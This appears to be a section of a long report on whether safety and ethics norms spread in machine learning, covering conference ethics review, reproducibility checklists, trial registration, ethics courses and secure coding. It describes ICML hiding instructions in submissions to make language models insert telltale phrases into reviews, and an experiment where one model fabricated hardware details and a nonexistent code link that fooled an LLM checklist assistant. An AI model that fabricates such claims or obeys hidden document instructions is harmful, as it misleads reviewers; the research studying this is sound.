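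Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that ethics flags should carry over when a paper is resubmitted. Authors would confidentially disclose the type of concern and explain whether they had changed the research or disagreed with the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the issue. The ordinary reviewers wouldn't see the earlier reviews or scores, which is important because NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a resubmission's previous reviews in case these reveal who wrote the paper.

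This would remove much of the incentive to make a concession and then forget it. But it would depend on authors answering honestly and rival conferences agreeing to ask the same question. A mistaken flag could also carry over from one conference to the next, although the author's right to dispute it would help. Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to match ethics reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, so that authors find it harder to dismiss criticism as a misunderstanding.

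Another proposal is to review ethics before the research is complete. Before submitting a full paper, authors would have to submit a plan while they could still change how they collected data or designed experiments. This addresses the timing problem and resembles what university review boards do, but it would add another round of review to a system that can barely manage the existing one. Conferences could reduce the burden by requiring early review only for riskier work, such as projects that use personal data.

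Impact statements may also be worth keeping even if they rarely change the paper they appear in. In 2020, three quarters of theory papers included a real statement, although their authors could easily have declined. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 16% of respondents had sought outside help, and some supporters of the rule thought reflecting was the most valuable part. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. Hecht and colleagues had predicted that some authors would copy boilerplate from one paper to the next, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

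However, Liu and colleagues warn that writing statements could also teach the wrong lesson, because authors who keep writing that harms are outside their control may come to believe it. Ashurst and colleagues reasonably think that one year with little guidance was too short to judge what statements could achieve, but NeurIPS ended the experiment before anyone could find out. Researchers could still compare the later projects of people who had to write a statement in 2020 with those of similar people who published elsewhere. Until someone does, the evidence that statements teach reflection consists mostly of a small survey and a few impressive examples.

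### More papers, and papers written with AI

Ethics review also depends on people having time to do it. The number of papers flagged for ethics review at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, partly because the conference grew. ICLR's growth figures imply about 19,600 submissions in 2026, so reviewers flagged about 5.6% of them. If NeurIPS reviewers flagged the same share of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025, about 1,200 would need ethics review. With two ethics reviews per paper, roughly the average in Liu and colleagues' sample, and a limit of five papers per volunteer, NeurIPS would need about 480 ethics reviewers. In 2026, NeurIPS scheduled most of its ethics reviews for two weeks in July.

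Language models make impact statements less informative. In 2020, even a dull statement usually meant that an author had spent some time thinking about harm. A model can now write a better one in seconds. NeurIPS allows this, since authors may use any tool to write a paper if they take responsibility for the content. A conscientious author might use a model to find risks they had missed, but readers can't easily tell that author from one who pasted in the model's answer without reading it.

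Conference organisers also have more basic problems to deal with. ICML warned authors that if they submitted low-quality AI-generated work, or split one result into several thin papers, it might reject every paper by anyone on the author list. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, a blog post by leimao, describes how the conference also had to police its reviewers. Some had to work without language models, while others could use them to understand a paper but not to judge it. ICML hid instructions in the submitted files that would make a model insert telltale phrases into a review. These measures protect the quality of peer review, but they do little to make authors or reviewers consider the harm that research could cause.

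Researchers can also avoid conference review by posting a paper on the preprint server arXiv, where no peer reviewer checks what they write about its effects on society. Hecht and colleagues saw this gap in 2018 and wanted journalists to fill it by asking researchers about the downsides of their work. Some of the group thought journalists shouldn't cover preprints at all.

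## When do reporting checklists change scientific practice?

Impact statements are hard to grade because nobody has agreed on what a good one contains. Other submission rules require something a reader can easily check for, such as a link to the code or a sentence on whether the scientists assigned animals to groups at random. Researchers have measured the effects of several such rules and tested one in a randomised trial.

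### The code policy at NeurIPS

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes three measures that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 to make results easier to reproduce. The organisers adopted a policy to "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. Authors had to complete a checklist about how they had run their experiments and reported the results. The organisers also invited outsiders to try to reproduce accepted papers, and volunteers signed up for 173 of them.

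The share of NeurIPS papers that came with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. But this comparison can't show how much of the rise the policy caused, because there was no group of similar authors who weren't subject to it. ICML, which only encouraged authors to submit code, reached 67% in the same year. NeurIPS also introduced all three measures together, so nobody can separate their effects. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

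The organisers did little checking. For about 40% of submissions, authors said they had supplied code for review, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that code was provided but looked at it only 2,255 times. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. They found that the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. At NeurIPS, the share rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 points a year afterwards. These trends could miss a single jump in 2019, but they don't suggest that the programme made code sharing grow faster.

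The checklist seems to have affected hardware reporting more than code sharing. The share of NeurIPS papers that described the computers used had been growing by 0.8 percentage points a year, then grew by 11.7 after the checklist was introduced. An author can add this information in a sentence, but few had much reason to until someone asked. Code sharing takes more work, but it was already spreading for other reasons.

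Recognition may be one of those reasons. In *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) found that papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Better papers may be more likely to come with code, but an author who believes that sharing code brings citations has a reason to share it without being told to.

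### Does the released code work?

Hicsonmez and colleagues also tried to download the code, and found training or testing code for 38% of NeurIPS papers in 2021, 51% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. Some links were dead, and others led to a page that had read "code coming soon" for more than a year, so this method gives lower figures than counting the papers that promise code. Their figures are also lower than Coakley and colleagues' because they include theoretical papers, which may have no code to release. They describe a marked decline in 2025, but the share moved by about two points or less at four of the five conferences they studied.

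Having the code makes a result much easier to reproduce. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of 22 highly cited papers. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven that shared code and data, but only five of the 15 that shared data alone. Code was useful even when it was poorly documented, but attempts usually failed when the data was poorly documented.

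Coakley and colleagues used those two success rates to estimate that 64% of experimental papers were reproducible in 2024, up from 28% in 2014. In 2024, 64% of papers shared code and used open data (86% success rate), and another 27% only used open data (33% success rate), so the calculation is 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64. These estimates have limited support because the success rates come from only 22 papers, all from 2016 or earlier.

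In a newer study, *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had five people independently rerun the main experiments from 36 ICML 2026 papers, with help from AI coding tools. Of 1,463 published results, 70.3% agreed with the reruns. Another 12.5% ran but gave a different answer, 12.7% could not be run because of faulty code or missing material, and the rest needed too much computing power or restricted access. The sample was favourable because the researchers had already excluded papers that had no available code or needed very large computers.

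### A checklist nobody checked

The ARRIVE guidelines list what scientists should report about animal experiments, including how they housed the animals and chose the sample size. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but reporting barely improved. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (IICARus), Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested whether a checklist would help.

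Between March and June 2015, the journal PLOS ONE randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to two groups. It handled 844 as usual and, for the other 845, asked authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist giving the page where they had dealt with each item. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the trial. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, then examined the 672 accepted manuscripts.

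No paper in either group met all 38 parts of the guidelines. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant parts in the ordinary group and 39.5% in the checklist group. The only clear improvement was in describing the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, which 74.1% of papers in the checklist group did, compared with 52.1% in the ordinary group.

About 91% of the accepted papers in the checklist group came with a completed checklist, but nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts. If authors didn't return one after a reminder, their paper went ahead anyway. Asking for the checklist added a median of three days in the editorial office.

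Meeting all 38 parts is very demanding, so it isn't surprising that no paper did. The checklist may have had smaller benefits. The share of papers that stated whether the scientists had assigned animals at random was 41.5% in the checklist group and 29.1% in the other group, but Hair and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance and didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance.

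Written instructions may do even less. The American Physiological Society twice updated its advice to authors after an audit found poor statistics in the Journal of Neurophysiology. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* describes a second audit, of 580 papers from 2019 and 2020, in which several practices had not improved or had worsened.

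### What changed when editors got involved

The Nature journals began requiring a checklist for life-science papers in May 2013. They asked for it during revision, when authors had already spent months on the submission and could reasonably hope for acceptance. Editors helped them complete it. A team based at the University of Edinburgh measured the results in *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019), known as the NPQIP study.

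The team looked mainly at four items: random assignment, blinding (keeping the researcher unaware of which animals received the treatment), the choice of sample size, and any animals left out of the analysis. Before the change, none of 203 papers on animal experiments covered all the relevant items. Afterwards, 31 of 189 did (16.4%). In matched papers from other journals, the figure stayed at about 1%. In the PLOS ONE trial, where nobody checked the forms, 0.9% of papers in the checklist group covered a very similar set of four items, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

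This makes checking look important, but the two studies differ in other ways. NPQIP wasn't a randomised trial, and Nature's editors may have become stricter about reporting generally. The NPQIP team never saw the completed checklists, so it couldn't tell how strictly editors had enforced them. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared Nature with the journal Cell. It also linked the checklist to better reporting, but found no clear change in how often papers reported the animals' sex.

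Better reporting also didn't necessarily mean better experiments. Authors could satisfy the checklist by admitting that they hadn't taken a precaution. After the change, 42 of 184 papers reported blinding, up from 8 of 198, and in another 73 the researchers said they hadn't used it. These admissions help readers decide how far to trust a result, but they belong to the second stage of uptake because the researchers mentioned the precaution without adopting it. In some of the 42 papers, the researchers might also have used blinding anyway and left it out of an earlier draft.

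### Refusing to publish unregistered trials

Medical journals used a stronger threat against a different problem, selective publication. Drug companies could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones, and doctors had no way of knowing about the rest. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would refuse to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them publicly before enrolling patients. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register.

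Researchers responded almost immediately. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of trials in the main American register rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000 in those five months. This study also had no comparison group, but such a sudden rise is hard to explain without the deadline.

Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 published trials and found that fewer than half had been registered with a clear main outcome before the trial ended. Of those that had, 31% showed some discrepancy between the registered outcome and the published one. Many journals had evidently checked for a registration number without reading the registry entry.

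Results reporting improved more slowly. A 2007 US law required many trials to post results on the register within a year of finishing. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) found that about 13% of trials probably covered by the law had met the deadline. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 41% of later trials, which were subject to clearer rules, met the deadline and 64% reported eventually. The law allowed fines of $10,000 a day, but the government had not yet imposed one. Companies had little to gain from posting disappointing results, and journals couldn't pressure a company by refusing to publish results it didn't want published.

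### Can AI do the checking?

Checking takes time that conferences with thousands of submissions don't have. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to use a language model for the task. Before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, volunteers submitted papers with their completed checklists to an assistant built on GPT-4, which compared the two and suggested improvements. Reviewers never saw its comments. The assistant received 234 submissions, some of them revised versions of the same paper.

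Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the tool, about 70% found it useful and a similar share planned to make changes. In the 52 survey responses that described problems, authors complained of inaccuracy in 20 and excessive strictness in 14.

Authors submitted a second version for 40 papers. They changed at least one checklist answer in 22 cases and at least one written justification in 39. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Some authors also planned to improve the paper, but when asked what they would change, more mentioned the checklist justifications (14) than details of experiments, data or computing (6).

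Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether an author could fool the assistant. They had another language model rewrite the justifications up to three times without changing the paper. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The second model invented a description of the hardware and a web address for code that didn't exist, and the assistant accepted both.

Today's models would probably catch more of these inventions, but even a capable checker can't verify from text alone that an experiment took place. Running the code is a much better test, and AI agents are now quite good at it. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents given only the paper and the original code reproduced an average of 76.4% of the results that people had already reproduced. With better-prepared code and instructions, they reproduced 92.6%.

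### What the more successful rules had in common

| Rule | Can someone verify compliance? | Who checked? | Cost of refusing | Gain from complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS code policy | A link easily, a result with more work | Reviewers, if they wished | Usually none | Possibly more citations | Sharing kept rising at about the same rate |
| ARRIVE checklist at PLOS ONE | Yes, but slowly | Nobody | A reminder | Very little | One of 38 parts improved |
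| Nature checklist | Yes, with fewer key items | Editors, to an unknown extent | Possible delay or rejection | Publication in a leading journal | Full reporting of four items rose from 0% to 16% |
| Trial registration | Yes, in a public register | Journals, often superficially | No publication in leading journals | The right to submit there | Registrations rose by over 70% in five months |
| Posting trial results | Yes, in a public register | Regulators, rarely | A fine that nobody had imposed | Little, or a loss if results were poor | 41% on time |

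Anyone could see which trials had missed their deadline, so being able to verify compliance clearly wasn't enough. The biggest sudden change came when refusing had serious consequences and complying meant only filling in a short form. Code sharing shows that a practice can also spread without a penalty if authors benefit from it, much as some developers wrote model cards voluntarily.

Five cases can't show how much each feature matters, because several features changed together. Nature's editors were more attentive than PLOS ONE's, and publication in Nature was more valuable to researchers. The outcomes measured also differ, and registering a study is much easier than running a well-designed experiment.

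### What this predicts for a safety test

Suppose a conference wanted authors who release a new AI model to report a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. The easiest way would be to add a checklist question. The evidence from PLOS ONE suggests that nearly everyone would answer it and few would change their work. Authors would also risk little by refusing, since a "no" on the NeurIPS checklist rarely leads to rejection. *MLE Agents* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, answered "No" to the question about sharing code and data, citing proprietary material.

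If area chairs required a clear statement before acceptance, many more papers would probably report whether the authors had run a test. Many would report that the authors hadn't, as happened with blinding at Nature. Readers would still learn which models nobody had tested, and having to admit it might embarrass some authors into testing their next model.

To get more tests, the conference would have to make acceptance depend on the results. As in trial registration, it could require authors to name the test in a public register before running it, so that they couldn't quietly switch to an easier one. But it would also need to require the results, or it would probably end up, as medicine did, with full registers and missing results.

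Authors' incentives would be worse than they are for code, because a finding that a model is dangerous could delay its release or bring bad publicity. Voluntary reports would therefore tend to come from people with reassuring results, which makes independent checking more important. A reviewer or an AI agent could repeat the test on a random sample of papers if the models can be downloaded by anyone, but a company would have to grant access to a private model, and some test questions may be too dangerous to publish. Repeating a weak test would only confirm the weak result, so the conference would also need to specify how hard the tester should try to draw out the dangerous ability.

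A conference could evaluate such a rule by copying the PLOS ONE trial. It could randomly assign papers that introduce new models to either a checklist question or a requirement for checked results, then count how many authors ran an adequate test. It could also check whether those authors test their next models without being asked, as they should if the norm lasts.

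## Do safety and ethics courses change what engineers do?

Courses reach people earlier than conference rules do, and they reach engineers who will never submit a paper. But teachers rarely see what their students do at work years later, so most evaluations record what students think at the end of term.

### What students learn now

The Association for Computing Machinery, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence want every computing student to learn some ethics. Their latest joint curriculum guidelines, CS2023, ask universities to teach how computing and society affect each other and what part students play in that, but universities don't have to follow them. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) cites a survey in which only 33% of universities required an ethics course.

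Courses specifically about AI safety are newer and often small. Harvard's course on alignment and safety had 65 students in autumn 2025. Students rated it 4.43 out of 5, compared with a department average of 3.99, according to Harvard University's *2025 Fall Harvard FAS Course Evaluation* (2025). At MIT, a student group runs an eight-week reading group on misalignment and AI policy, which requires no work outside the weekly meetings, according to MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). Courses on "responsible AI" may cover quite different topics. Columbia University's *Teaching Future Engineers to Question AI* describes a class of 32 whose teacher told them they didn't need to worry about a future superintelligence to see AI causing harm.

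BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge, reaches far more people with free online courses. It aims its 30-hour technical course at machine learning researchers, software engineers and policy professionals. According to its *About us*, it had 400 participants in 2022 and 3,500 in 2024, and the total had passed 10,000 by 2026. These figures include people who took courses on governance and biosecurity.

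MATS offers much more intensive training. It gives each fellow a mentor, a $15,000 stipend and 12 weeks to do research, and it trained 446 people in its first four years. Other organisations run similar fellowships. The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that such programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026.

The share of machine learning students who take any of these courses seems to be unpublished, but it is probably small. Even if all of BlueDot's 10,000 participants were machine learning researchers, they would equal little more than half the number of people who reviewed papers for ICLR in 2026. But the share may be rising, since BlueDot's yearly enrolment grew almost ninefold between 2022 and 2024, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22%.

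### Two textbooks

A textbook can introduce students to AI safety even if they never chose to study it. More than 1,500 universities have used *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Earlier editions treated AI as the design of machines that pursue objectives people give them. The fourth edition (2020) still teaches the methods for this, but argues that it is the wrong way to design powerful machines, because people can't write down everything they care about. Russell and Norvig want machines to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from them.

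A small calculation shows why uncertainty could make a machine safer. Suppose a robot thinks a plan could be worth anything from −50 to +50 to its owner, with every value equally likely. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0. If it first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, the owner will stop the harmful half of the possible plans and allow the good half, which are worth 25 on average:

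0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 25 = 12.5

The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. If it were certain that the plan was worth +20, it would gain nothing by waiting. The argument also assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one.

Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024, free online) gives more attention to the people and institutions around AI systems. It has chapters on safety engineering, complex systems and governance, and explains why companies might race each other even if they would all prefer to slow down. Someone who builds ordinary software could probably apply its advice on backup safeguards more easily than Russell and Norvig's advice on objectives, which would require a different kind of AI system.

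Readers of Hendrycks's book have mostly chosen to learn about safety, while readers of Russell and Norvig's are often taking a general AI course. Lecturers can skip the safety sections of Russell and Norvig's very long textbook, so the number of universities using it doesn't show how many students read those sections. There seems to be no study of whether readers of either book build systems differently.

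### Recruiting specialists is a separate aim

Safety courses may try to recruit specialists or to change how everyone else works. Their organisers usually report career changes, which measure only recruitment.

In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of the alumni who responded were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. But only 72 people responded, or 46% of those who had finished the first four programmes. That implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they worked on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. Alumni who had left the field probably had less reason to answer, so the true share is likely below 78%.

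A larger problem is that people who apply to such a programme already want the career. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, according to an analysis of its admissions. Many of those 120 people would have found safety jobs anyway, because MATS selects people who are keen and unusually capable.

BlueDot's 2022 alignment course admitted 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 of the 342 did. But 85 of the 105 newcomers had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field, and the organisers thought that most of the other 20 would not have entered it without the course. That puts the course's effect at about a fifth of the increase, which is still a good return at £440 per student.

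80,000 Hours makes a similar adjustment. It reports that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot had reached held full-time safety jobs, and supposes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to enter the field, which would credit BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. The figure of nearly 1,000 is uncertain, since BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* page says only that hundreds of its alumni work on making AI go well.

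MATS could measure its effect on careers quite well by comparing the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected. The two groups should be similarly keen and capable, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme.

The other 6,000 people on BlueDot's courses matter more for spreading safety norms. Some of them presumably went back to building recommendation software or medical tools, but neither BlueDot nor 80,000 Hours reports whether they now test those systems more carefully. Recruitment could even slow the spread of safety norms. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a new norm needs an advocate, and a course that persuades the most worried engineer on a team to join a safety organisation removes that advocate from the team.

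### What evaluations of ethics teaching measured

Ethics teachers have more experience teaching ordinary engineers. In 2017 Harvard started Embedded EthiCS, in which philosophers add one or two sessions and an assignment to existing computer science courses. In the machine learning course, students discussed the dispute over COMPAS and then designed a fairer hiring algorithm. The founders hoped that students would get into the habit of thinking about ethical questions if they met them in course after course.

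*Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes the pilot, which covered 14 courses over three semesters. In every course, more than 80% of the students surveyed found the sessions interesting, and in all but two, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. These surveys measured only interest, immediately after class. But Lattman's *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that few students take the programme seriously and that many find it "funny-bad".

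Kopec, who now directs the Harvard programme, tested similar teaching at Northeastern University in autumn 2021. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues asked students to rate their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after at most two class sessions. Of 416 students, 189 gave usable answers both times.

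| Statement, paraphrased | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Designing technology involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need help from experts in other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

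The last statement was a check, because the sessions could not have changed how sure students had been before university. Their average answer still rose by 0.08. The second and fourth statements moved by about the same amount, so only the changes in the first and third are convincing. The study had no comparison group, and students already held most of these views before the sessions. They also said afterwards that the sessions had motivated them to deal with ethical problems in their careers, with an average score of 4.03, but nobody followed up to find out whether they did.

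Researchers at the University of Toronto tested whether the effect of ethics teaching grows with repetition. According to Abdalla and colleagues' summary, first-year students became more interested in ethics and more confident in handling it after one session, but more sessions in the same semester didn't raise their confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, and new sessions only brought them back to the earlier level. These results weaken the hope that repeated teaching builds a lasting habit, though they too are evidence about attitudes, not behaviour.

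### An experiment with the ACM's code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) used a stronger design. The researchers recruited 63 students and 105 professional developers and asked each to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They randomly chose about half to see the ACM's code of ethics, which they described as the backbone of the company's culture. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, including ones about collecting users' data, taking code home and reporting a problem.

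Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. In one situation, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who didn't.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the code had changed one in ten people's answers, the difference would probably have gone undetected. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the code added to that message. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, which may be more ethical than what they do under a deadline. A code that didn't change even those answers probably has little effect at work.

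They also found that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal by name would write the software, while students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. Those 19 may simply care more about such things, but the result suggests that teachers should try teaching real failures before abstract principles. It also fits the record of adversarial robustness, where companies responded more to attacks they had seen than to papers.

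### What happens after graduation

An ethics session has to compete with everything else an engineering degree teaches. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (Cech, 2014) repeatedly surveyed 326 students at four American colleges during their degrees and found that they became less concerned over time about their ethical responsibilities and the public consequences of technology.

Abdalla and colleagues studied where students apply for jobs, which is the first big choice many make after their courses. On average, the 129 respondents in Canada and the United States ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six named factors. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. When shown a conflict between their stated concerns and a company's record, only 55% said they were now less likely to apply. Some blamed a hard job market, and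 others said somebody else would do the work anyway.

Nearly all of these students had received some ethics teaching, so the survey can't show what they would have done without it. It also can't show how they will behave at work, since an engineer who joins Amazon for the salary may still test a model carefully.

Cech and Finelli (2024) come closer to measuring conduct at work in *Learning to prioritize the public good*, a survey of more than 500 practising American engineers. Nearly a third had never been trained in their duty to the public. Goldenkoff and Cech report in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* that engineers who had such training at university were 30% more likely than untrained ones to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have acted on one. Training from employers or professional societies made comparatively little difference.

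This is encouraging because it concerns actions, possibly many years after the course. But the engineers reported their own training and conduct. Someone who cares about public safety is more likely to choose an ethics course, to remember it, and to describe a disagreement at work as an ethical issue. The survey can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of already caring about public safety.

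The best evidence that teaching can change conduct comes from finance. In 2010 the American qualifying exam for investment advisers began to include fewer questions on rules and ethics and more on technical material. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who took the version with more ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave companies experiencing scandals, and their departures predicted later scandals. Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019) puts the sample at nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives.

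Advisers didn't volunteer for extra ethics training, so self-selection is a much smaller problem here than in the surveys of engineers. The groups qualified at different times, though, so something else about those years might explain part of the difference. The result is harder to apply to machine learning. Advisers have to pass an exam and follow rules that define misconduct, whereas a machine learning engineer who skips a safety test breaks no professional rule. MIT Sloan quotes Sutherland as saying that ethics training can work by making people value their reputation more, but often nobody finds out about a skipped test.

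### What short evaluations could miss

Defenders of these courses can reply that end-of-term surveys measure the wrong thing, because a shared vocabulary may matter only once enough people have it. An engineer who has never heard of prompt injection can't warn a colleague about it, and a manager who has never heard of it may not understand the warning. If so, an evaluation of one class would not detect the benefit.

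Courses may also make a subject respectable. According to Harvard University's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025), the founders of Embedded EthiCS once had to work hard to persuade computer scientists to give up class time, but now can't meet demand. The programme has helped universities including Stanford, Toronto and the Technion in Israel to start their own. Kopec attributes much of the rise in interest to ChatGPT, so the programme may have benefited from a change it didn't cause. Even so, it had teachers and materials ready when professors started asking for them.

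Some students also become teachers. One MATS graduate told the organisers that they had got others at their university interested in alignment, and that their adviser was going to offer a safety course. If that happens often, counting only the first group of students greatly understates the effect, although it may take years for new teachers to train engineers who have any authority.

The survey by Abdalla and colleagues supports another argument for teaching, which may be the best one. About 22% of their respondents were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought their field shared that level of concern. If engineers wrongly believe that nobody else cares, they will keep quiet, and their silence will mislead everyone else. A class discussion could correct this without changing anyone's values. None of the evaluations of ethics teaching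 described here measured whether students changed their minds about what their classmates think.

These are reasonable arguments, but the defenders could use them to excuse any disappointing result unless they say what they expect to happen and when. More courses wouldn't be enough, because a subject can become a routine part of the degree without affecting anyone's work.

### A study that would test it

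A university with more requests for ethics or safety sessions than it can meet could choose at random which courses get them. Researchers would record how much teaching each student received, then contact the students again two and five years after graduation. They would pay the graduates to build a small machine learning system, without mentioning safety or ethics, and plant a problem in the data. For example, the test questions might also appear in the training data, or the data might cause the model to fail badly for one group of users. The researchers would record who found the problem, who reported it and who fixed it. Security researchers have used a similar method to see whether programmers store passwords safely.

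The study would have to be fairly large. If 20% of graduates who hadn't taken the course found the problem, and the course raised this to 30%, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of the graduates dropped out of the study, researchers would have to start with about 580 in each group. They would need even more if they assigned whole classes to each group instead of individuals, because classmates influence one another. An American research project listed by Grantome planned to follow about 60 engineering master's students into work. Interviews with 60 people could explain why graduates speak up or stay silent, but they couldn't reliably detect a ten-point difference.

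To test whether the courses spread a norm, researchers would also have to study the graduates' colleagues. They could ask employers for records of which tests each team ran before and after a graduate joined. If the norm spreads, teams that hired a graduate who took a course should start running more tests than teams that hired one who didn't, including on projects the graduate didn't work on.

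## How far did secure coding spread in fifty years?

A study that followed graduates for five years could miss a norm that takes decades to spread. Secure coding, which means writing programs so that attackers can't misuse them, has a much longer record. Programmers have had published principles since 1975, and for some common errors they have had a simple remedy that works. AI safety has few remedies that good, so secure coding should be an easier norm to spread.

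### Two old errors

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as 20 letters for a customer's name. In the programming language C, nothing automatically stops the program from copying a 50-letter name into that space. The extra 30 letters then overwrite whatever comes next in memory, an error called a buffer overflow. Often the program crashes. But the neighbouring memory may record which instruction the program should run next, and an attacker who chooses the extra letters carefully can change that record and take control. Checking the length before copying prevents this, and some newer languages, such as Rust, check it automatically.

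SQL injection affects programs that send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname, and builds each command by putting single quotation marks around whatever the visitor typed. If a visitor types O'Brien, the command fails because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can type an apostrophe on purpose, followed by SQL that the database then runs, perhaps returning every customer's details.

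The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it treats anything in the blank as a name, even if it looks like a command. This takes only a special function call, according to *BREW* (2015), a paper about a deliberately insecure website for teaching. Some programmers instead "escape" the input, marking each risky character so that the database reads it as ordinary text. Escaping is weaker because attackers can get around an imperfect escaping function.

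### From principles to annual lists

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One was to give each program only the access it needs, and another was to refuse access unless somebody has granted it. A third was to make protection so easy to use that people would apply it routinely, which is close to the idea of a safe default.

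In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread partly by exploiting a buffer overflow in a common network service. People at the time estimated that it reached about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the Internet. After that, professional programmers could be expected to have heard of buffer overflows.

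Detailed public explanations followed in the 1990s. In 1996 the hacker magazine Phrack published "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", which explained buffer overflows, and in 1998 it published an article describing SQL injection. In *The 2025 most dangerous software exploits list* (2026), the blogger Borepatch, who once taught computer security, recalls demonstrating another of today's top four weaknesses to a class in 1994.

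In 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software by using a buffer overflow, 13 years after Morris used one. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The company then halted work on new Windows features for weeks while thousands of developers took training and searched their code for flaws. In 2004 it required most of its products to follow its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security tasks for each stage from design to release.

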